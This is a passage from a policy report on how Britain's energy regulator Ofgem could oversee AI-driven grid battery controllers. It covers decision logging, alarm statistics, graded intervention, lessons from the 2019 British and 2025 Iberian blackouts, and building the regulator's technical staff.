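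Industry influence is harder to deal with. Companies propose the projects, supply much of the expertise and work closely with the regulator's staff for months. Ofgem's consultation drew responses from 32 organisations, and the 23 that agreed to be named include network companies, energy suppliers, software firms and a university, but no consumer group. In 2018 Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, objected to the whole idea of sandboxes, arguing that companies should have to follow the rules.

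Vullo's remark applies better to programmes that relax rules than to Ofgem's technical sandbox, which leaves the rules in place and keeps the tests away from customers. Interested parties can still influence which questions are tested and how the results are reported. Ofgem plans a representative steering group, and respondents asked it to manage conflicts of interest. Ofgem has also said it will not act as a technical or commercial adviser. It could go further by publishing each pass criterion before testing starts, giving consumer representatives and independent engineers places on the steering group, and having staff who did not run the trial make the later licensing decisions.

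Sandboxes also take skilled staff away from other work. An engineer who spends three months helping one volunteer cannot spend that time inspecting a company whose controller is already running. This is easier to justify when the regulator expects many similar applications. If one trial produces a test that fifty battery companies can use, Ofgem does not have to settle what to test with each company separately. If the trial produces only a favourable report on one company's product, the engineer would have been more useful elsewhere.

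Even a well-run sandbox leaves out companies that choose not to join. Trading rules avoid this problem because they bind every firm, and energy regulators could do the same for any controller that can cause harm before anyone can intervene. A sandbox would help regulators decide which stages and evidence to require, and a licence condition or technical code would then apply those requirements to every company.

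## Monitoring live systems, intervening and investigating failures

A regulator can enforce such a condition only if it can find out what a company's controller has been doing. The controller makes 21,600 decisions a day, too many for anyone to remember, so the regulator has to rely on records.

Suppose that at 17:42:08 one winter evening, the battery controller orders a 30 MW increase in charging while the grid is short of power. The device that enforces the operating limits blocks the instruction, so the grid is unaffected. The next morning, an engineer wants to know why the controller gave that order.

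### Records that allow a decision to be reconstructed

| Record | Entry for 17:42:08 | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised time | 17:42:08.000, from a satellite clock | Whether this came before or after events at other companies |
| Inputs | 50.12 hertz from the controller's meter; charge at each site | Whether the decision or the reading was wrong |
| Model version | Version installed on 3 November | Which model to run again in a test |
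| Limits in force | Cap of 4 MW; no extra charging below 49.8 hertz | Whether somebody had changed a limit |
| Output | Charge 30 MW more | What would have happened without the limits |
| Action taken | No change; limiting device's own meter reads 49.70 hertz | Whether the limit worked |
| Overrides | None | Whether a person made the decision |

The two frequency readings differ by 0.42 hertz, so the engineer should check the controller's meter first. She can also run the recorded inputs through the recorded version of the controller and see whether it gives the same output. If the output also depends on data stored from earlier readings, the log has to include that data, or the test may give a different result.

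Decision records are cheap to store. At one 2-kilobyte record every 4 seconds, a year of records takes up about 16 gigabytes. However, records 4 seconds apart would miss an oscillation that repeats every second, so each site also needs a recorder that measures voltage and frequency many times a second and saves the readings around any disturbance.

When several companies compare logs, their clocks need to agree closely. If a battery site disconnects 0.3 seconds after a wind farm, but the battery site's clock is one second behind, the logs will show the batteries disconnecting first. EU rules require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time. Battery sites need less precision, and a satellite receiver can easily keep a site's clock accurate to a millisecond.

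The log should also show which program supplied each input, in case a program contains a trained model the company does not know about. Internal auditors warn in the Chartered IIA's *Ofgem AI Assurance Call for Input* that automated controls can degrade over time, which is a reason to keep recording whether the limits work after they pass their first tests.

### What the operator watches and what the regulator receives

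The company's control room needs information within seconds, because its staff can still act on it. A regulator needs less information, less often, to judge whether the company has the system under control. One reasonable division would be:

| Information | Control room | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency, power and battery charge | Every 4 seconds or faster | Only in incident files and samples |
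| Alarms | At once | Monthly count, with the number that proved real |
| Near misses, such as the blocked order at 17:42:08 | At once | Within a day if serious, otherwise monthly |
| Limit breaches | At once | Within a day |
| Overrides by staff | At once | Monthly rate, with reasons |
| Model changes | Before installation | Before installation |
| Logs | Continuously | Samples from times that the regulator picks |

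Frontier Economics' *Response to Ofgem's Call for Input on AI Assurance* (2026) includes similar measures. For system and trading uses, it suggests tracking forecast errors in different conditions, actions outside expected parameters, near misses, limit breaches, how often staff override the system and whether the fallback works. Each firm would set tolerances in advance and decide which events, such as a major model update or a failure at another firm with the same supplier, would make it reconsider the whole design.

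Frontier Economics also separates monitoring, which means checking whether a system is working as expected, from review, which means checking whether those expectations are still right. The distinction is useful because a controller can stay within its tolerances for years while the grid around it changes. But Frontier Economics is a consultancy and has not tested these proposals in a control room. A firm that sets its own tolerances can set them too loosely, so the regulator should approve the most important tolerances for fast controllers.

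Override rates are easy to misread, because a low rate could mean that the system is good or that staff have stopped checking it. Takeover rates from California's driverless car tests are also hard to compare. Companies with testing permits must report how far their cars drive and how often a safety driver takes over. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will need fewer takeovers per mile than one that tests in central San Francisco, and a cautious safety driver makes a car look worse by taking over more often.

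California's Department of Motor Vehicles has since added measures that depend less on the driver's judgement. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes new rules that require data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. The equivalents for the battery controller would be the number of orders that the limits blocked and the time spent on the fallback.

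When the regulator samples logs, it should concentrate on the minutes when frequency was below 49.8 hertz and the minutes around each alarm. It could also check a few random minutes to see whether the log is complete. Each minute should contain 15 decisions, so a minute with 12 needs an explanation.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the company's software compares each decision with the old fixed rule and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. If 0.1% of normal decisions trigger an alarm, the controller's 21,600 decisions a day produce about 22 false alarms. Suppose also that a real fault occurs once every 100 days and the software detects 95% of faults. In 100 days, staff will see an average of 2,160 false alarms and 0.95 real ones, so about one alarm in 2,300 is real.

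An engineer who spends two minutes on each alarm will lose about 43 minutes a day and could easily go three months without finding a fault. Most people would start to ignore the alarms long before then.

The company could alert staff only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three consecutive decisions all triggering one would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, and staff would get a false alert about once every 127 years. If each wrong decision during a fault has a 95% chance of triggering an alarm, the first three will all do so 86% of the time, and a lasting fault gives the software more chances to detect three in a row.

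Waiting for the third alarm takes 8 seconds. If each instruction is capped at 4 MW, a fault could add only another 8 MW of error in that time. In the earlier emergency, which had no cap, customers would start losing power after about 4 seconds. Waiting for three alarms is therefore reasonable for alerting staff, who need two minutes to respond anyway, but it could be too slow for triggering an automatic stop.

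The 127-year figure is also much too optimistic because, as in simulation, successive decisions are not independent. An unusual but harmless condition that triggers one false alarm will often trigger the next. Suppose each false alarm has a 50% chance of leading straight to another. The 22 daily alarms would then arrive in about 11 groups, a quarter of which would reach three in a row. Staff would get nearly three false alerts a day, and about one alert in 270 would be real. That is still better than one in 2,300, but engineers would have good reason to doubt each alert.

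A second check that uses different information would help more. A separate device could compare the batteries' power meter with the grid frequency and raise an alarm when the batteries are making a shortage worse. Suppose this check has the same error rates as the first but makes its errors for unrelated reasons. If staff were alerted only when both checks agreed, they would get a false alert about every 46 days, and the two checks together would detect 90% of faults. About three in ten alerts would be real, without the 8-second wait. This calculation would not hold if a storm disturbed both checks, so the company should measure the false alarm rate on its own past data, including stormy days.

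### Graded intervention

A regulator that can only ignore a problem or shut a system down will probably ignore many problems. It needs steps in between, and the company should know beforehand what would trigger each one.

If the battery controller had four unnecessary automatic stops in a month, the regulator could send the company a question, which it would have a week to answer. If the answer were poor, or the limits had blocked several dangerous orders, the regulator could tighten a limit, for example by halving the cap or reducing the batteries the controller commands from 400 MW to 100 MW. If a dangerous order got past the limits, the controller would go back to giving advice while the fixed rule ran the batteries. Suspension would remove the controller altogether, and would be appropriate if the company had hidden records or could not explain a serious failure.

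With these steps, the regulator is trying to prevent the next fault. They would not stop a fault in progress, which is the job of the automatic stop and the engineer on duty.

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) tightened a limit on Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, by barring its cars from freeways. Waymo's cars use infrastructure rather than run it, so their mistakes cannot spread through a network as a grid controller's can. But the DMV also had to decide how much of a working service to stop because of one recurring fault.

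The DMV's April 2026 rules let it limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather. On 18 May, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo paused its freeway rides. It also recalled thousands of cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company's filing described more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year.

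On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo from carrying passengers or testing driverless cars on freeways, though the public did not learn of the ban until 17 November. Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. It also paused freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

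Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said nobody was hurt on Route 101. It also says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A car can have a good average record and still handle road closures badly. A ban on the whole service would also have removed it from streets where the DMV had not identified the same danger. The DMV's strongest argument was that the fault had returned. A spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

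The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. That standard needs a numerical threshold, such as failure at fewer than 1% of closures. About 300 varied tests without an error would support the claim that the cars meet it.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they did not always stay stopped for police hand signals. Police direct traffic on city streets too, so restricting where the vehicles drive contains only some of the known faults.

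California also lets local emergency officials act much faster. They can mark an area as closed, and driverless car companies must then direct their vehicles to leave within two minutes. A grid operator could have a similar power to order the battery controller onto its fallback without waiting for Ofgem. The operator would have to judge the timing, because a weak grid may have no other source for 400 MW.

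### The British power cut of 9 August 2019

Investigations of two large power failures show the effects of poor records. Both failures involved conventional automatic controls, many of which were operating as their owners had set them. Investigators did not attribute either failure to AI.

The first began with lightning. The sequence below comes from Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020).

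| Time after the lightning | Event | Total generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Lightning causes a fault on a line north of London, and protection equipment clears it within 0.08 seconds | 0 |
| About 1 second | Small generators disconnect, the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm cuts its output by 737 MW, and a steam turbine at Little Barford power station stops | More than 1,130 MW |
| Next few seconds | Frequency falls so fast that more small generators disconnect | About 1,500 MW |
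| 25 seconds | Reserves stop the fall at 49.1 hertz | About 1,500 MW |
| About 1 minute | A gas turbine at Little Barford shuts down, and more small generators disconnect at 49 hertz | At least 1,990 MW |
| Under 80 seconds | Frequency drops below 48.8 hertz, and relays disconnect 1.15 million customers | |
| About 90 seconds | Staff at Little Barford shut down its last turbine | |
| 5 minutes | Frequency is back at 50 hertz | |
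| 45 minutes | All customers have power again | |

Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* gives the figure of 80 seconds. The system operator had reserves for a loss of 1,000 MW, so it ran short almost immediately.

At Hornsea 1, the turbines' controllers responded unstably to changes in voltage. The same instability had appeared about ten minutes earlier without reducing output. Earlier modelling had also suggested problems at the wind farm's full planned capacity of 1,200 MW, but its operator, Ørsted, had not discussed them with the system operator. Ørsted had planned a software update for 13 August but installed it on 10 August, the day after the power cut. Reporting these warnings might not have prevented the failure, because the modelling had not predicted trouble at the 799 MW that Hornsea 1 was producing. But it would have given the system operator a reason to ask questions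 before the wind farm grew.

Automatic disconnection of customers contained the failure, and frequency was back above 48.8 hertz within 0.2 seconds. The disconnection also cut off small generators, some of which were supplying reserve. Relays disconnected 892 MW of demand, but net demand on the national grid fell by only 350 MW, so about 550 MW of generation was probably lost too.

The effects spread to the railways because trains of two related types had the same settings. When frequency fell below 49 hertz, 29 of these trains shut down automatically. Drivers restarted some, but 22 needed a technician, and the disruption led to 371 cancelled services.

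Ofgem could not establish exactly which small generators had failed, or why. Most local network companies recorded generation only every half hour. If a 100 MW solar farm stops for five minutes, its half-hour average falls to about 83 MW, and a passing cloud could cause the same drop. Ofgem estimated that small generators accounted for 1,300 to 1,500 MW of the losses, possibly more than the large power stations. Some may have had manufacturer settings that neither the owner nor the network company knew about. The steam turbine at Little Barford stopped because three speed sensors disagreed, and no one had established why they did.

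Ofgem also found that the companies paid to provide the fastest reserves had delivered 17% less than they should have, and that the system operator could not show it had a robust way of checking their performance. The system operator had let both large power stations reconnect before anyone knew the root cause of their failures. The battery company should face a stricter rule, under which its controller stays on the fallback until somebody has explained the fault or at least shown that the limits would contain it if it happened again.

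Ofgem opened its investigation on 20 August 2019 and published its findings on 3 January 2020, 147 days after the power cut. A joint committee of government, Ofgem and industry had published interim findings in October. The owners of Hornsea 1 and Little Barford each agreed to pay £4.5 million, and two local network companies paid £1.5 million between them for reconnecting customers too early. The payments were voluntary, and Ofgem did not formally rule that anyone had broken the rules.

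Ofgem's report set out nine actions, most of them further reviews, and some led to lasting changes. Ofgem later approved a new approach to frequency in the grid's security standard, under which the operator regularly assesses the risks and the cost of covering them. Ofgem's review of system operation recommended an operator independent of National Grid, and NESO took over that role in 2024.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

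The blackout in Spain and Portugal was much larger and happened even faster. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate it. The panel presented its findings in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), which is the source for most of this sequence of events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants producing 208 MW disconnect |
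| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada producing 355 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces producing 928 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:19 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The system collapses |

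The 208 MW figure is from Enlit, and Spain's nuclear safety regulator, CSN (2026), gives the time of collapse. The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the loss near Granada. Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

The Iberian failure began with excessive voltage, unlike Britain's, which began with a shortage of power. Grids can lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When a plant that absorbs reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises at nearby plants. Protection equipment may then disconnect those plants too, raising the voltage further.

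Many Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Some conventional plants did not keep to the required levels, and many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid. As in Britain, equipment in both countries automatically disconnected customers, but this could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers helps when there is too little power, but it also leaves lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage.

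Automatic switching of shunt reactors might have helped. Spain also uses these large coils, which absorb reactive power, to control voltage. Staff switched them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

The investigators had great trouble getting data. ENTSO-E's *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025) records that the association asked the Spanish government for help in May 2025 because power companies, citing confidentiality, were reluctant to share information. According to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025), the panel's first phase of data collection took five months and about 150 formal requests. Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, said that "some data simply doesn't exist", mainly for small units such as household solar panels.

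Passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) show that the panel still lacked important data when its investigation ended. Owners of some plants that disconnected before the collapse had no fault recordings, so the panel could not determine why those plants had stopped. Some clocks were also too inaccurate to put events in order, which is a serious gap when one disconnection may have caused the next.

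The panel started work on 12 May 2025, published the facts on 3 October and issued its final report on 20 March 2026, 326 days after the blackout. According to Agence Europe, the Spanish government had already published a report in June 2025 that criticised planning by the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Red Eléctrica (2025) replied that its daily calculations had assumed that power plants would meet their obligations. The government and Red Eléctrica both had a stake in the findings, which is a good reason to have outsiders lead such an investigation. ENTSO-E chose the panel's leaders from operators that the blackout had not affected, though the panel also included the Spanish and Portuguese operators and regulators.

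Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, acted before the final report on the blackout. In June 2025 it approved rules, already in preparation before the blackout, that let renewable plants help control voltage continuously. In October it approved temporary changes to operating procedures after Red Eléctrica reported more rapid swings in voltage. Acting early was sensible because the weakness in voltage control was already clear, even though the exact order of events was still uncertain.

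Britain's system operator, NESO, says in *Future-Proofing GB's Power System* that it has already reduced many of the risks seen in Iberia but must continue to improve its testing and monitoring, particularly for voltage. Both investigations, almost six years apart, lacked adequate information about small generators. Poor records at each of the battery company's ten sites could leave a similar gap.

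### Failures that only a regulator can see

According to Ofgem, stranded trains caused widespread disruption in August 2019, rather than a local delay, because many trains had the same settings, and the rail regulator also found software flaws on some trains. AI could create more of these hidden connections, because many companies may buy the same model, use the same weather forecast or depend on the same cloud service.

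Suppose fifty companies use the same battery software, and each normally averages one unnecessary automatic stop a month. A faulty update raises the average to 1.5. No single company is likely to notice, because even at the old rate it would have two or more stops in about 26% of months. But across all fifty companies, the total rises from about 50 to about 75. If the old rate still applied and the stops were independent, a total that high would occur less than once in 1,000 months.

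Bad weather could also cause more stops everywhere, so the regulator should compare these companies with others that use different software. It can do this only if every company reports its supplier and software version and uses the same definition of "unnecessary stop".

Frontier Economics suggests that Ofgem look for such patterns through its existing contacts with firms, incident reports and suitable new channels. It stresses that this would not replace firms' own monitoring. The approach would cost little to start, but the faulty update in this example might not cause an incident for firms to report until the grid was under stress. Regular counts of near misses and automatic stops would give an earlier warning.

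A regulator that finds such a pattern needs to tell every affected company quickly, including those that have not had a problem. It can name the software version even if it cannot name the company where the fault first appeared.

### Should regulators receive live data?

Some of these delays would disappear if regulators received data directly from companies' systems in real time. The Iberian investigators, who made 150 formal requests for data, might well have preferred this. Regulators could also look for shared faults every day, and companies could not quietly change their records before handing them over.

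However, live data would do little to stop a fast failure, because someone at Ofgem who saw the battery controller go wrong would still have to call the company. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock also takes at least five people. If fifty companies each forwarded all 22 of their daily alarms, the desk would receive about 1,100 a day, nearly all false. A live feed also could not include data that a plant's equipment never recorded.

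Security is a stronger objection. A central store showing how every large controller responds to the grid would be valuable to an attacker, and each connection to it could become a way in. One-way links, which let data out but nothing back in, reduce only the second risk.

Live access could also make it less clear who is responsible for a failure. If Ofgem received a warning at 17:42 and did nothing, the company might argue that Ofgem had accepted the risk. Staff at the company might wait for Ofgem to call. The law could state that receiving data does not count as approving what it shows, but after a blackout the public would still ask why the regulator had not acted.

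After the flash crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that brokers report every order to a central database in real time. The rule it adopted in 2012 instead gives them until 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Even with this later deadline, the database took more than a decade to complete and costs roughly $200 million a year to run. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names and addresses of individual customers, because of the harm a data breach could do.

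Next-day data is enough to investigate a failure or find a fault shared by several systems. Live data should go to those who can act on it, which in electricity means the plant's owner and the grid operator. Ofgem took this view after the 2019 power cut, when it set out to give the system operator and local networks, rather than itself, better real-time information about small generators.

Ofgem could detect whether a company has altered its records more cheaply than with a live feed. Every hour, the battery company could send Ofgem a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from the log. The code reveals nothing about the batteries, but if anybody later changed even one entry, the log would no longer match it. A company could still record false data to begin with, so Ofgem would need to compare some entries with the grid operator's measurements.

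Ofgem could then test the arrangement without waiting for a blackout. It would pick a minute from the past month and ask the battery company for all 15 decisions it made in that minute, with the inputs, limits and model version for each, by the next day. It would also ask NESO for the frequency during the same minute. If the company needed three weeks to find the records, or its clock was two seconds off NESO's, they could fix the problem before an investigation.

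## Building technical competence inside the regulator

When the battery company sends the records of its 15 decisions, someone at Ofgem has to know how to interpret them. If all 15 arrive on time and each shows a frequency of exactly 50.021 hertz, an official who only checks that the file is complete would pass it, but a control engineer would suspect a frozen meter, because the frequency of a real grid does not stay constant to a thousandth of a hertz for a minute.

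### Skills and numbers

| Task | Skill | Where a regulator should get it |
|---|---|---|
| Check a declared time to harm; judge limits and fallbacks | Control and power engineering | In-house |
| Decide whether test results support a claim; notice drift | Statistics and machine learning | In-house, with contractors for unusual models |
| Repeat a test, trace a model version, check that a log is complete | Software engineering and security | In-house, with contractors for simulated cyber attacks |
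| Judge drills, alarm screens and workload | Human factors, the study of how people work with equipment | Shared with other regulators |
| Write conditions that companies must obey, and defend them on appeal | Law | In-house |
| Secure evidence after a failure and establish the order of events | Investigation | In-house lead, with outside specialists |

A regulator should employ the people who choose the questions and make the decisions. It can pay others to produce evidence, for example by running a million simulations, as long as its own staff can tell whether the results answer the question. Regulators can share specialists whose skills each of them needs only a few times a year. For example, a human factors specialist who judges drills at power companies could do the same for railways and air traffic control.

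The team need not be large. Suppose fifty companies run fast controllers and retrain them monthly, producing 600 new models a year. If the regulator spends ten working days a year reviewing each company, two days checking each of 60 new models, and 100 days on each of two investigations, the work takes 820 days a year. That requires about five people if each has 180 days a year left after leave, training and meetings.

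With a team of five, however, nobody could cover for a specialist who left. If specialists stay for four years on average and each takes six months to replace, a team with only one person in a field will lack that skill 11% of the time. With two people, it will lack the skill only about 1% of the time. Two specialists each in control engineering, machine learning, software and investigation would make a team of eight, alongside the lawyers Ofgem already has. At £120,000 each, including overheads, the eight would cost just under £1 million a year, or about 3p per household.

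### Ofgem's skills and the April 2026 review

Ofgem has grown quickly without convincing the industry that it has the right expertise. It had 890 full-time equivalent staff in 2014/15 and 2,110 ten years later, according to the *Ofgem Review* (2026) by DESNZ, the British energy ministry. The eight specialists would be less than 0.4% of the 2,110.

Respondents to the review often pointed to gaps in Ofgem's technical and digital skills, including cyber security and AI, and in its knowledge of how energy companies work. They also complained of high staff turnover and thought that the FCA and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) were better at recruiting from industry. Some praised Ofgem's technical expertise, particularly in electricity generation. These are opinions, many from companies that Ofgem regulates, not measurements of its staff's ability. But complaints about turnover are credible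 when they come from people who repeatedly have to explain their business to new staff.

The ministry called for an audit of the skills Ofgem will need and for a workforce plan. It also wants more recruitment from industry, secondments and partnerships, and a board member to promote skills and cultural change. A "Cultural and Capability Transformation Plan" was due in the second half of 2026. The Department for Business and Trade's *Ofgem skills and capability review* (2026), launched in July, covers how Ofgem can recruit and keep the people it needs, draw on outside experts and respond to AI.

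The law firm SHMA's *Ofgem review 2026* suggests that changes to skills and culture should come before Ofgem's new legal powers. That order makes sense for fast controllers, because a power to change licences more quickly is of little use if nobody at Ofgem can tell whether a battery controller's cap should be 4 MW or 40 MW. The five actions on skills in the ministry's review are reasonable, but none sets a number of specialists or a test of competence. One useful test would be whether Ofgem's staff can rerun a company's simulation without the company's help.

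Ofgem has started on some of this. In its annual report for 2025–26, Ofgem (2026) lists failure to keep up with new technology among its main risks. Its responses include hiring and keeping technology experts, providing training, and making a successful case for more flexible pay. It has also launched an inspectorate to check how well network companies maintain their equipment, which could be a model for checking their software.

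Ofgem's internal auditors gave its workforce strategy their top rating, but across the year's audits they found recurring weaknesses in audit trails and in learning from past work. These weaknesses matter for a regulator whose work consists largely of asking companies for good records and remembering how earlier systems failed.

### The shortage of specialists

Government bodies struggle to fill technical posts. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that about half of the roles advertised in civil service digital and data recruitment campaigns in 2024 went unfilled.

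Pay is probably part of the reason, although DESNZ presents the link between pay and Ofgem's turnover as speculation by respondents. Ofgem gets most of its money from the companies it licenses, so civil service pay rules are a bigger obstacle than the cost of eight salaries. The FCA has a different legal status and more freedom over pay. DESNZ left open whether to change Ofgem's status, because that would require evidence that all reasonable steps within the present arrangement had failed.

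American regulators have also been losing people. The SEC's staff fell by about 15% in a year, to roughly 4,200 by mid-2025, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, lost about a third of its staff during 2025. These totals do not count technical specialists separately, but a small unit can lose its only expert in a general cut as easily as in a targeted one.

The private market for AI assurance is short of skills too. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) says providers struggle to find talent and keep pace with AI. More than 12,000 people work in the field in the UK, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, but they have no agreed competency framework or professional body to uphold standards. A regulator that hires an assessor therefore has to judge the assessor's competence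 for itself.

Energy companies have the same problem. Participants in the discussions behind Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) mentioned skills gaps and the risk of losing knowledge that only experienced staff hold. In the Chartered IIA's *Ofgem AI assurance call for input consultation response*, internal audit leaders from the sector describe AI assurance as still developing. Recruiting eight good people from network companies might weaken the teams Ofgem wants those companies to build. Training some of its existing engineers would avoid this but take longer.

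### Ways to obtain expertise

After the flash crash, American market regulators built specialist units. In 2013 the SEC began using a system called MIDAS, which collected about a billion records a day from the exchanges, timestamped to the microsecond. Gregg Berman, a physicist who had worked on the flash crash report, led the office that analysed these records. Another unit, staffed partly by former industry analysts, wrote software for the SEC's examiners. In 2014 the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said examiners had used it to check 17 million transactions by one investment adviser in 36 hours.

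The SEC hired Tradeworx, a high-frequency trading firm, to supply MIDAS for about $2.5 million a year instead of building the system from scratch. MIDAS was working much sooner than the SEC's consolidated order database, but the SEC had to rely on a firm from the industry it was watching. The arrangement was defensible because the data came from the exchanges and the SEC's own staff did the analysis. FERC set up a similar unit in 2012 to look for manipulation in electricity and gas markets. Both examples show that regulators can recruit people who understand fast automated trading, but neither unit had to judge a system that controls physical equipment.

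Laboratories suit work that needs expensive equipment or rare knowledge. The NRC buys much of its specialist research from national laboratories, including a study by Idaho National Laboratory of how nuclear plants might use machine learning. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has its own laboratory at Buxton, where scientists examine equipment after accidents. Ofgem would not need its own laboratory for a team of eight, but it could contract one to test control hardware. It should first ask whether that laboratory helped to develop the hardware, since many also work for industry.

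Ofgem can gain expertise faster through secondments than through recruitment. An engineer from NESO's control room could spend a year showing Ofgem's staff what happens during a disturbance, while an Ofgem engineer worked alongside NESO's planners. A secondee should not review their own employer, and one from a battery company should not see a rival's model. Secondments work only if permanent staff learn from the visitor; otherwise Ofgem loses the expertise when the secondment ends.

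Aviation regulators have learned by starting with easier cases. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing a camera-based landing aid, on how to check a neural network. In December 2021 the agency published its first guidance, for machine learning that assists people, and in 2024 it extended this to systems that work with people as a team. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also chose a gradual approach in its 2024 roadmap, which separates models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use. Ofgem could similarly begin with demand forecasts and advisory tools. But battery companies may not wait for Ofgem to finish, so at least two of its staff should work on fast controllers from the start.

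Regulators save money by sharing expertise, but somebody has to organise it. In 2022, Mhairi Aitken and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute proposed a shared hub of AI expertise for British regulators. In February 2024, the government announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills and tools. Divided equally among the country's 90 or so regulators, that would pay for about one specialist each for a year, so a shared team would be a better use of the money. Regulators can also share written work. In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint advice on developing AI for nuclear sites.

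The trade body techUK wants more of this joint work. In a November 2026 paper, which Buckley summarises, it proposes two connected systems. One would hold organisations to account through procurement, insurance, incident reporting and liability, and the other would build a profession through skills, certification, standards and practical ethics. Both would use shared test facilities and measurement science, including the National Physical Laboratory's new Centre for AI Measurement.

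The paper recommends that regulators invest in technical literacy and publish common expectations for AI assurance. It suggests they do this through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose members are the FCA, the CMA and the communications and data protection regulators, and with infrastructure regulators outside the forum, such as Ofgem. Common expectations would work well for log formats and declaring model changes, which differ little between a water company and a battery company. They would work less well for time to harm, which an engineer has to calculate for each network.

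techUK also wants suppliers to be able to reuse assurance evidence with several buyers. That would suit its members, who sell AI and assurance services, but it would also prevent pointless duplication. The three battery companies with the same software could share one security test. They could not share a test of how the batteries respond when a power station fails, because each company has different batteries and grid connections. Ofgem would need staff who can tell which results carry over, which takes more than general technical literacy.

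### Learning by practice

The NRC's AI plan for 2023 to 2027 makes a workforce proficient in AI one of its five goals. The agency already trains staff on reactor control-room simulators at its centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee, where they learn what operators see during a fault and how quickly conditions change. Ofgem's staff could do the same on a grid operator's training simulator. An official who has spent an hour in a simulator with alarms sounding is likely to be more sceptical of a company's claim that its engineers can always intervene within 120 seconds.

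Replaying past failures is a cheaper way to train staff. A trainer could give them the 97 emails that Knight Capital's systems sent before the market opened, then the minute-by-minute trading positions, and ask when they would disconnect the system. The trainer should change the names and some details so that nobody can answer from memory. Staff can also learn from Ofgem's Reg Lab and the pilot described in its *AI technical sandbox*, provided those who take part share what they learn with the colleagues who review live systems.

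For the battery controller, a useful exercise would be to hide faults in a file like those a company submits and give the team one working day to find them. The team would have a day's log of 21,600 decisions, NESO's frequency record, a test report, an inventory entry and the results of a staff drill.

| Planted item | Evidence in the file | What a competent team concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen meter | Frequency stays at exactly 50.021 hertz for ten minutes, or 150 records, while NESO's readings change | The controller could not have responded to a power station failure, and the company needs an alarm for readings that stop changing |
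| Wrong cap | After maintenance at 14:00, the limit is 40 MW per instruction instead of 4 MW | A fault could have taken the batteries from full discharge to full charge in 80 seconds, so the fallback should run them until the company has corrected and tested the limit |
| Untested version | The version number in the log changes at noon and no longer matches the test report | The tests do not cover the model in use, and the company has not declared a change |
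| Flattering drill result | The company timed 120 seconds from the alarm, which came 30 seconds after the first wrong instruction | The intervention time is 150 seconds, so the cap should fall from 4 MW to 3.2 MW |
| Decoy | The batteries charge more while frequency is 49.85 hertz | This breaks no rule, because the ban on extra charging begins below 49.8 hertz |

Each of the four real faults is worth three points: one for noticing it, one for explaining it from the right records and one for choosing a suitable response. A team loses a point for a false accusation, such as calling the decoy a breach. The pass mark could be 9 out of 12, but a team that misses the wrong cap should fail whatever its total, because that fault could cause a blackout. On the untested version, the team should say it cannot tell whether the new model is safe, and a confident guess either way earns no points for that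 part.

One good result is weak evidence of skill, because a team that finds all four planted faults could still be one that misses up to 53% of such faults, at the 95% confidence level. If it finds 30 different faults in a row, that bound falls to about 10%, which would take about two years with four new faults every three months. Outsiders should plant the faults, since colleagues tend to choose ones they already know how to find. Ofgem could also give the file to a contractor before hiring it, which would partly make up for the lack of an agreed competency framework.

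### Dependence on the companies

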